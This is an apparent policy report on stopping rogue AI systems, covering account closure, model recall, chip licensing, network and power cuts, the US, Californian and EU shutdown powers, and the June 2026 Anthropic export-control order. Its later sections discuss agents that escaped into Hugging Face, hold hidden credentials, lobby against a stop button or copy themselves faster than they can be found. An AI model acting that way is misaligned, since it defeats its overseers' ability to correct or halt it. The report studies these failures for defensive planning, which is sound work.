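| Electricity | Utility, grid operator | Sites without backup power | Sites with generators | Seconds to days | Neighbours and the grid |

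### Closing one account

If the painting system's cloud copy orders unwanted paint, the cloud provider can close that copy's account in seconds without affecting any other customer. Localised shutdown works well here because the provider knows which copy is at fault and which computers it is using.

A narrow stop is also easier to justify on weak evidence. By the same comparison of costs that sets a monitor's trip level, if a needless pause costs £500, pausing is worthwhile once the chance of a £1 million incident is above about 0.05%. If needlessly closing the whole data centre would cost its other customers £1 million, closing it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%. The provider can therefore pause the account early and investigate while the agent is off. It can also save the contents of the agent's working memory first, which investigators would lose if someone cut the power.

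Some activity may continue after the account closes. The paint supplier will still deliver orders it has accepted. Many online services issue access tokens, which are passes that work until they expire. If the agent has given an hour-long token to a sub-agent on another company's computers, the sub-agent can keep ordering for up to an hour, unless the supplier checks each token against a list of cancelled ones.

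The more general weakness, according to Colgan and colleagues, is that an agent may hold credentials no human knows about. They report that agents have already acquired and used such credentials. An operator who cancels every known password may therefore fail to cut off the agent's access.

The right level therefore depends on the incident. In an example from Feldgoise and colleagues, companies could stop a criminal who is using a commercial model by blocking a network address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops, which different owners would have to coordinate.

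### Models the developer can't recall

A developer that runs a model on its own or rented computers can withdraw it from every customer within minutes. This stops the rogue painting system, but it also cuts off a pharmacy that uses the same model to check prescriptions. Sub-agents that use another developer's model keep running.

The developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people hold. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers license their weights to customers for private use.

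Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses the weights of a leading model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space for their computing. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but the model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

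The building's operator could still disconnect the firm's machines without affecting anyone else's. That would be a good localised shutdown, but somebody has to trace the agent to the building first, and the operator has to be reachable and willing. Colgan and colleagues think people would most want a power cut in cases like this, where the system is moderately dangerous, the hardware is identifiable and nobody can shut down the software.

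Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are harder still to stop. The developer can take down its own download page, but it can't delete copies that people already have. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

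Switching off the hardware doesn't delete the model's weights. Anyone who holds the weight files can start the model again on other machines, so a lasting stop also requires someone to find and secure those files.

### Chips that need permission to run

A switch inside the chip could stop a model that its developer can't reach, because even an open-weight model needs hardware to run. Under the Center for a New American Security's licensing proposal, a chip might check a digital signature on its licence and stop when the licence expired. The issuer would disable the chip by withholding the next licence.

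The length of the licence determines how quickly this method stops a chip. With seven-day licences, a chip would run for another three and a half days on average after the issuer decided to stop it. One-hour licences would reduce the average to 30 minutes, but a fault that kept the licensing service offline for an hour would then stop every chip that depended on it. A direct "stop now" signal would be faster but, unlike an expiring licence, it wouldn't work if somebody had disconnected the chip from the network.

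These switches were still only proposals in 2026. In September, The Indian Express (2026) reported that some experts wanted to build them into GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, partly because it is hard to get every company in the world to follow a rule. The redesign could take years, because manufacturers would have to avoid making the chips slower.

Chips already in use would probably still lack the switch. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would make up half of all capacity after one year and an eighth after three. Training a leading model without permission would then be much harder, but an eighth of the world's capacity is ample for running one. Chip-level disabling therefore looks more promising as a future control on large sites than as a way to stop a single escaped copy.

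### Closing one building

Shutting down a data centre stops every copy of an AI system running there, even if nobody knows which machine the dangerous copy is using. But large online services usually run at several sites so that a fire or a broken cable at one doesn't interrupt them. When one site closes, ordinary routing software sends its work to the others.

Suppose a service runs at five sites, each able to handle 100 units of work and each 70% full, for a total load of 350 units. If one site closes, the other four can handle 400 units, so they can take on the full load at 87.5% of capacity, and users may not notice the closure.

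| Sites closed | Remaining capacity | Share of service that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100% |
| 2 | 300 | 86% |
| 3 | 200 | 57% |
| 4 | 100 | 29% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Even the second row overstates how much a shutdown affects a particular agent. If the service turns away 14% of requests at random, an agent whose software makes up to three attempts will get each request through 99.7% of the time. Many programs retry automatically, so this can happen without the agent resisting the shutdown.

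Small companies build in this redundancy too. In *Data Centers Don't Have To Break The Grid*, the newsletter writer liberalandlovingit describes founding a software firm with two public web applications, both of which could easily have run on a single server. The firm ran them on two servers in each of Iowa, Europe and Australia, so that US customers could use the European servers if the Iowa site failed.

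An operator who wants to stop a service that runs at several sites has to stop it at the routing level or at every site at once. Closing one building is more useful when the work can't move, for example because an AI agent controls equipment in that building or needs data stored only there. Closing a building can also interrupt a large training run, which is difficult to move at short notice, though the developer can usually resume from the last saved version.

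### Disconnecting the network

Cutting a site's network links leaves the agent running but stops it from reaching anything outside. Investigators can then examine it while it runs, and reconnecting is quick if the alarm was false. This would be a poor way to stop a painting robot, however, because the agent can still damage whatever is inside the building.

A cooperative building operator can unplug the cables. Without the operator's cooperation, Colgan and colleagues explain, the authorities have to get many private parties to block every path, including transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks meet. Suppose a site has six links under separate control, and each controller has a 90% chance of acting within an hour. The chance that all six links are down by then is only about 53%. A link that stays up might be a slow one meant for remote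 maintenance, but it could still carry an agent's instructions to a sub-agent elsewhere.

Blocking only the agent's network address leaves the building's other tenants connected. The block works only while that address stays the same, and cloud services routinely assign new addresses when they restart a program.

### Cutting the electricity

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how data centres prepare for power cuts. NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over immediately. Many designs use batteries, which only have to last until a backup generator starts. Others use the energy in a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts.

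Data centres can keep running for hours without power from the grid, as an event in Virginia showed. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed, and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six faults in 82 seconds. Data centres with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. Some had controls that count disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, keep the site on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

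A second, larger event occurred on the morning of 22 July 2026, when another line failed and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts left the grid. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. According to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), the data centres returned within 30 minutes. An engineer who designs data-centre power systems writes in a Power Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), that in such a transfer the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

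In both events, the data centres' own equipment disconnected them while the wider grid was still working, so neither tested a deliberate shutdown. But a battery system responds to a loss of voltage whatever the cause, so it would respond in the same way if a government ordered the power cut. A substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025 is a closer comparison. Citing the state's environmental agency, Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that data centres supplied by the substation used backup power for several days.

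Grid operators count on data centres being able to run on backup generators when disconnected from the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the grid operator PJM obtained an order allowing transmission companies to take data centres with backup generation off the grid as a last resort, S&P Global reports. PJM also warned large customers to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, though ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, says PJM did not have to use this step. Moving data centres onto generators frees electricity for homes but would not stop the computing.

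A power cut also fails to get around an uncooperative building operator, because the generators are on the operator's side of the connection and the utility can't turn them off. Getting around such an operator is the main reason for making a power cut a separate rung. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US electricity law also provides no quick way to order a power cut.

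A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 27,000 litres an hour, nearly a full road tanker. Fuel suppliers could therefore shut the site down by refusing to deliver, but only once its stored fuel ran out. A supply that lasts 48 hours at full load would last about 20 days if the operator turned off nine-tenths of the equipment, and the remaining tenth could easily include the dangerous agent.

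There is plenty of equipment for running data centres without the grid. Potomac Local's *AI's Growing Power Bill* (2025) quotes a conservation campaigner as saying that Virginia had permitted more than 9,000 diesel generators by August 2025. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that Amazon rewired its Mississippi data centres after the utility Entergy warned that it would have to take them off the grid at peak times. Ordinary commercial pressure is thus making some sites less dependent on the grid.

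Some new sites may not need the grid. Mint's *Big Tech has it wrong* describes a campus that Amazon has begun building in West Texas with up to 7.65 gigawatts of its own gas-fuelled power. No utility could disconnect it, although somebody could presumably close the gas pipeline. The trend may not last, because private power is expensive and investors know little about its reliability. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) suggests that further problems could leave AI more dependent on the grid than many companies hope. Utilities could then still cut grid power to these sites, but the sites would also have backup generators.

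Regulators are beginning to collect the information needed to plan a power cut. Power Magazine reports that NERC has asked grid planners to obtain data centres' backup-power settings and details of how they reconnect. NERC wants this information to keep the grid stable, but it would also help an authority predict what would happen at a site after a cut. NERC's draft rules in summer 2026 covered sites above 20 or 50 megawatts, depending on the draft, and a site running one copy of a model could be far smaller.

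### The damage from a wide stop

Cutting off a whole region would reach copies of the AI system that nobody had located, but it would mostly harm people with no connection to the system. Dominion, the utility for much of Virginia, says two clusters of data centres in the north of the state process 70% of the world's internet traffic. The figure is hard to verify, but even if the true share is far lower, the clusters could still carry services that hospitals, banks and emergency services need.

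Cutting the power could also damage the grid. When data centres suddenly stop drawing power, generators produce too much for the remaining customers, and frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026, the rise in voltage caused about another 1,100 megawatts of demand to drop off the grid. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in about nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. The two clusters can draw up to about 6,400 megawatts if their peaks coincide, around 1.7 times the demand lost that morning. A planned shutdown would be safer but slower if done in stages, giving power stations time to reduce their output.

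The last resort in Gruetzemacher's scheme, shutting down critical infrastructure, would do far more harm. Without electricity, patients could lose life support, and without computer networks, deliveries of food and other essentials could break down. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends stockpiling food and medicine and arranging spare power capacity, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a drastic stop when it is necessary if they expect the harm to be manageable. The argument for preparing is persuasive, especially since the same supplies would help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. A national shutdown still wouldn't be a sensible response to an agent that somebody could stop by closing its account.

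### Who else could use the switch

A remote kill switch is a target for attackers. The Indian Express reports concerns that a software off switch could make AI systems more vulnerable to hackers, and similar fears about kill switches in smartphones. The potential damage depends on how much the switch controls. Somebody who steals the password to one account can interrupt one customer's work, while stealing the signing key for a chip-licensing scheme might enable an attacker to block licences across a country, or issue them to chips that the authorities want to keep off.

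One safeguard is to give each site its own key. This limits what a thief can do with one stolen key, but makes it more work to respond to an emergency that affects many sites. Another safeguard is to require several people to approve each command. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and each key holder has an 80% chance of responding to an emergency call within half an hour.

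| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can use the switch | Chance that a genuine stop is late |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | 5% | 20% |
| Any three of five key holders | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five key holders | Less than 0.0001% | 67% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve a shutdown protects better against both stolen keys and absent holders than relying on one person. Requiring all five makes the switch very secure but usually too slow. This comparison assumes that thefts and absences are independent. If all five keys are on the same company network, one break-in could expose them all, and if all five holders are on the same flight, nobody can use the switch until the plane lands.

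## Who may order a shutdown

Dividing the keys to a kill switch among several holders protects it against theft and staff absence, but doesn't settle who may order a shutdown or what happens when those people disagree. A developer may think a shutdown unnecessary when a government thinks it urgent, and either may be wrong. An institution that can order or refuse a shutdown is a veto point, just as a power cable is, and the rule for combining several institutions' judgements affects how well the kill switch works.

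### One party, two parties or all three

Suppose a developer, a cloud provider and a government agency all watch the same AI system. Each has a 0.8 probability of ordering a stop in time in a real emergency, and a 0.01 probability of ordering one in a false alarm. The table assumes that the three decide independently.

| Rule | Real emergencies stopped in time | False scares that cause a stop | Chance of a needless stop in 100 scares |
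|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may stop the system | 99.2% | About 3% | 95% |
| Two of the three must agree | 89.6% | About 0.03% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 51.2% | One in a million | 0.01% |

If each of three parties independently orders a stop with probability p, the chance of a shutdown is 1 − (1 − p)³ when any one of them can order it, p³ + 3p²(1 − p) when at least two must order it, and p³ when all three must.

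Small shutdowns should need only one party's decision and wide ones should need more, because the best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with requiring two parties to agree, letting any one of the three act alone catches another 9.6 emergencies in every 100 but adds about 2.9 needless stops in every 100 false scares. If there are 100 false scares for each real emergency, the change is worthwhile when a missed emergency is more than about 31 times as harmful as a needless stop. Pausing the painting system's cloud account easily meets that condition, but withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on may not. Requiring all three parties to agree is better than requiring two only if a needless stop is about 13 times as harmful as a missed emergency, which could be true of cutting off a country's electricity but of very little else.

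In June 2026, OpenAI kept a hacking test going on the advice of one on-call team. A rule that let any one team pause a test might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.

The independence assumption is the weak part of the calculation. If all three parties rely on the developer's monitoring, and it misses one emergency in ten, the any-one rule catches only about 90% of emergencies, even if each party still acts in 80% of them overall. Shared information also weakens the all-three rule. If one false scare in 200 comes with a faulty log that all three parties believe, the rule allows a needless stop in about 0.5% of false scares, about 5,000 times the figure in the table.

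Shared interests have a similar effect. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An auditor who worries about the next contract adds less to a vote than an independent one. The state's advisers suggested that officials could assign auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

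### Where the powers stand

The table shows the main powers that legislators have adopted or proposed, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who could stop a system | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security, by an order to the company | House bill, not law |
| Frontier Act (US) | Secretary of Commerce | House bill, not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The company | Senate bill, not law |
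| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Organisations with agents on their networks | House bill, not law |
| California's proposal | State officials | Drafted by the governor's administration, not law |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Adopted in 2024, with duties phased in |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |

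The four federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that substantive action was unlikely soon, because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists it as H.R. 9917, in committee. The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means. A company is covered only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500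 million from the system in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year and could change them.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. It would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent work to an earlier version.

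The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
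- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. One party can therefore stop the system, in the terms of the voting table. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check. Keeping the weights lets investigators study the model and the company restart it if the order was a mistake.

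A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then is denied. A company that receives a mistaken order could therefore wait a week for its first answer. Companies can also challenge an order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

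Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, the larger fine would be crippling. A company earning $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, could pay the fine with a quarter of its revenue and keep running. The government would then need its other remedy, asking a court to intervene.

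The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. This leaves a gap, because the Hugging Face breach began during an internal evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The government could argue that agents loose in another company's systems have left the "controlled environment" that the bill requires for red-teaming. It's less clear whether that argument would overcome the exclusion for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so its drafters may not have considered such a case. The bill might not apply at all to a model that its developer has never offered to outsiders.

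The bill is also narrower than its publicity suggests. Office of Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have already occurred. Concealment and sabotage both count as incidents, however, so the power could still apply well before any deaths.

### Other answers in Congress

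The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States and let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill, which required every senator's consent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

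The company's engineers usually know the system best, which is a practical reason to leave the decision with the company. But they work for the party that loses the most money when the system stops. If commercial pressure cuts the company's chance of acting in an emergency from 80% to 50%, adding an agency with an independent 80% chance of acting would raise the chance that at least one of them acts to 90%.

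The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Because it covers development, it could apply to a model before release, when the AI Kill Switch Act might not.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, develop ways to find, monitor and shut down dangerous agents already at work on government and corporate networks. The guidance would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and decide whether their actions fall within accepted uses. Tracking matters for shutdown because an organisation can't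 switch off an agent it doesn't know it has.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping training and shutting down every copy the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

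Two years later, after the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea with an order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. It told officials to consult experts and report within two months on possible changes to state law, but did not itself impose a kill switch. One possible change was a kill switch for leading models, with an independent organisation continually verifying the switch's effectiveness, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Another was to classify loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack, as a critical safety incident.

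The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends giving officials the power to halt a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

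The proposal improves on the federal bill by letting officials act before an incident happens and requiring them to end the stop. The experts also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days under existing state law. Under the 15-day limit, a company could have legally reported the Hugging Face break-in after it was over. CalMatters adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, so the company would normally have the first chance to act. That makes sense when the company is quick and honest, but officials would need a short deadline for deciding that it has refused.

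The state has no such power until lawmakers pass the legislation. On 23 November Newsom said that his administration had drafted it and wanted them to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December, which gives them little more than two weeks.

### Europe's stop button and market powers

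The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop an AI system between the people who use it and the officials who regulate the market. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. This is similar to the rule for machinery. It leaves the decision to somebody near the work, which doesn't help if that person sees only one of many copies of the system.

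The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the American bill's daily maximum, this penalty grows with the company. But the Commission's power applies to what a provider puts on the European market, so it is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that has escaped from a test inside a laboratory.

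### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The US government has already caused the shutdown of two leading models without any of the proposed laws. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Fortune (2026) confirms the scope of the order and reports that the company's less powerful models stayed available.

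The administration and Anthropic described the danger differently. An administration official said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them too. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

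Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. It took 18 days to undo an order that had stopped the models in an evening.

The speed is encouraging, but the conditions were about as easy as they could be. Anthropic ran the service, knew how to switch it off and chose to obey an order it disagreed with. Nobody had to find a hidden copy, and the models didn't resist. The case shows that a government can stop a commercial service quickly when the provider cooperates, but governments have to prepare for other situations too.

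The order was also blunt. It concerned foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. If the worry was one jailbreaking technique, a proportionate order might have told Anthropic to block that pattern of use, an option the AI Kill Switch Act lists. The bill would also have required the government to identify one of the four kinds of incident. A jailbreak that exposed minor flaws would probably not qualify, though the definition of lost control is broad enough that an official could try to argue that it did.

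### Why the law can't cut the power quickly

A government that gets no cooperation faces a much harder task. Colgan, Bradley, Morse and Trager examined what would happen if the United States decided that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and that its electricity had to be cut. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do this both lawfully and fast enough.

Officials may not know where the agent is running, and backup generators could keep it going. No legal authority clearly covers the case, either. If the private firms involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. A judge could order a data-centre operator to shut down, but getting the order takes time. The powers that officials might use to make network companies disconnect a site are unsuitable, untested or both.

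A compelled power cut therefore works like a unanimity rule, because it fails if any one of the required parties doesn't act. If an agency, a judge, a utility and the operator of the backup generators each independently have a 0.8 probability of acting in time, the chance that all four do so is only 41%. Having to search for the building would lower it further.

Authorising a shutdown is hardest in moderate emergencies. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They are more concerned with a moderately dangerous agent, like the one that extracts payments in their hypothetical case. People may be unable to agree quickly that such an agent is dangerous enough to shut down, and a capable system could make agreement harder by influencing the people who decide.

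They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism. The mid-sized firm in their hypothetical case might well fall below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, and an order to the model's original developer wouldn't reach the firm's copy. The Secretary could lower the threshold, but the bill still gives no explicit power to order a utility or network company to act.

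### Disputes over who should hold the power

Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Much of the disagreement is about whether to trust the government of the day. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the bill's catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. An official could threaten a company with a shutdown to win an unrelated concession, and a company losing its main income might give in before any court heard the case.

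The June order gives this worry some substance, but it also supports the opposite conclusion. Without a kill-switch law, the government was able to take two models away from everybody by using export controls. It didn't publish the order, and by Anthropic's account its letter didn't explain the concern. A statute could require evidence, limit the measures and set deadlines for review. Anthropic objected to the order but still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

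One compromise would let any one party start a stop but require a second party to agree within two days for it to continue. With the probabilities used earlier, about 3% of false scares would still cause an interruption, but only about 0.03% would cause one lasting longer than two days. However, the stop would also lapse in about one real emergency in ten, unless the extra time produced better evidence. California's proposal is partly similar, with a judge as the second party, but there the stop continues unless the judge suspends it, which is safer when the danger is real.

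A more ordinary objection is that shutdown rules would cause disruption. Opposing Kennedy's bill, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A badly drafted law could cover such software, although the revenue and computing thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would exclude most of it. The larger risk is to services built on a covered model, such as a hospital's prescription checker. In June, customers could at least turn to Anthropic's older models. A legal duty to keep a fallback ready would limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown order.

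Another worry is that the power could create a false sense of security. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly argues that detection is the real bottleneck, since nobody can shut down a system they haven't detected. Criminals could still run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of any US order, and shutting down an agent wouldn't undo a break-in it had already carried out. These are sound reasons not to treat the bill as a defence against crime, but they do little to weaken the case for having the power over the commercial systems it does reach. The same critic complains that nobody has defined who decides or how fast. The bill does name the Secretary, but it sets no time limit for the initial decision, and a week of consultation would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

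Drills would expose some of these weaknesses before an emergency does. California's advisers want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A useful drill would include the officials as well as the engineers and start with an incomplete report about an agent whose location nobody knows. It should measure how long the participants take to agree on an order, and how long the company takes to restore the service once they decide the alarm was false.

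## How a resisting system can defeat localised shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, points out that a simple off switch for the broomstick that keeps filling the cauldron would stop only that broom, not any other broom or automatic cauldron-filler it had made. He argues that every plan and device the system creates needs its own off switch, so that people can abort them one at a time or all together, with little further effect on the world.

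### Sub-agents the switch doesn't reach

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. It always earns 1 point for each electric car. The agent can also build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. For the same price, it can choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it.

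Without a safety correction, the agent chooses the stoppable sub-agent, because it would lose points on every petrol car built after the button press. But it also lobbies people to delay the press. Holtman removed the lobbying with a correction similar to utility indifference, but the agent then no longer cared which sub-agent it built. To restore its preference for the stoppable one, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which the agent couldn't reach a minimum score after the press.

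The penalty still misses some sub-agents. The score after the press counts only finished cars, so a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines doesn't affect the score, and the agent has no reason to make that sub-agent stoppable. Similarly, a stop rule for the painting system that counted painted cars would not cover a sub-agent that orders paint.

A designer could penalise every unstoppable sub-agent, but would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stopped". Holtman gives the example of a hobby club, funded by the agent, whose members build petrol engines. Once the stop button is pressed, the agent would presumably end the funding. It is less clear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop its members from continuing with their own money.

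Holtman also suggests making stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones, so that an agent buying parts on the open market would normally choose them. In the end, the proposal relies on a capable agent having an incentive to keep control of its sub-agents because it may need to give them new work. That is plausible, but it leaves the sub-agents' off switch with the agent, which doesn't help the owner if the agent itself is resisting shutdown.

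Operators also have to decide what counts as the same system. A fine-tuned version, or a new model that the agent has trained, may continue the original task under another name. If some of these successors lack a working stop function, even by accident, they will keep running after each local shutdown, and repeated shutdowns could leave a growing share of successors that don't respond to them.

### A race between copying and finding

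Suppose each copy of an escaped system makes another every 10 days, and operators take 5 days to find and close each copy. Each copy leaves 0.5 successors on average, so the number of copies falls. If operators take 20 days, each copy leaves 2 successors and the number grows. The average number of successors is the time taken to find and close a copy divided by the time a copy takes to make another, so in this example the number of copies holds steady if operators take 10 days.

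The table is an illustration rather than an estimate. It starts with 100 copies and treats these times as averages, with copying and closure equally likely at any moment.

| Day | Copies if finding takes 5 days | Copies if finding takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 5 | 450 |
| 60 | Fewer than 1 | 2,000 |
| 90 | Fewer than 1 | 9,000 |

If finding copies remains slow, a single large operation only delays the system's spread. Shutting down 90% of the 2,000 copies on day 60 would leave 200, and the total would return to 2,000 about 46 days later. Shutting down 99% would extend the delay to about 92 days.

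Acting early also helps because operators may shut down a lone copy before it makes another. Even when operators take 20 days to find a copy, a single copy and all its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is about one in a thousand.

The average time to find a copy can be misleading. Suppose operators find 90% of the copies in 3 days, but the rest run where nobody cooperates and take 60 days to find. The average is 8.7 days, which is below the break-even point. But if these remaining copies make their successors in equally uncooperative places, each makes six before it is found, and that group grows while the others disappear.

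In their analysis of power cuts, Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device.

Operators can try to slow the copying as well as speed up the search. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was tightening access to model weights, which an escaped agent would need in order to run a copy of itself elsewhere. Axios reports that the same agents had also entered other companies' systems, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm. Responders have to identify and contact each additional company, and persuade it to check its machines.

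Gruetzemacher expects shutdown to become abruptly harder once an incident spreads beyond one data centre. The incident probably won't stop at two or three, so responders may have to go from closing one building to restricting networks across a country. If they don't know which machines the system is using, they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

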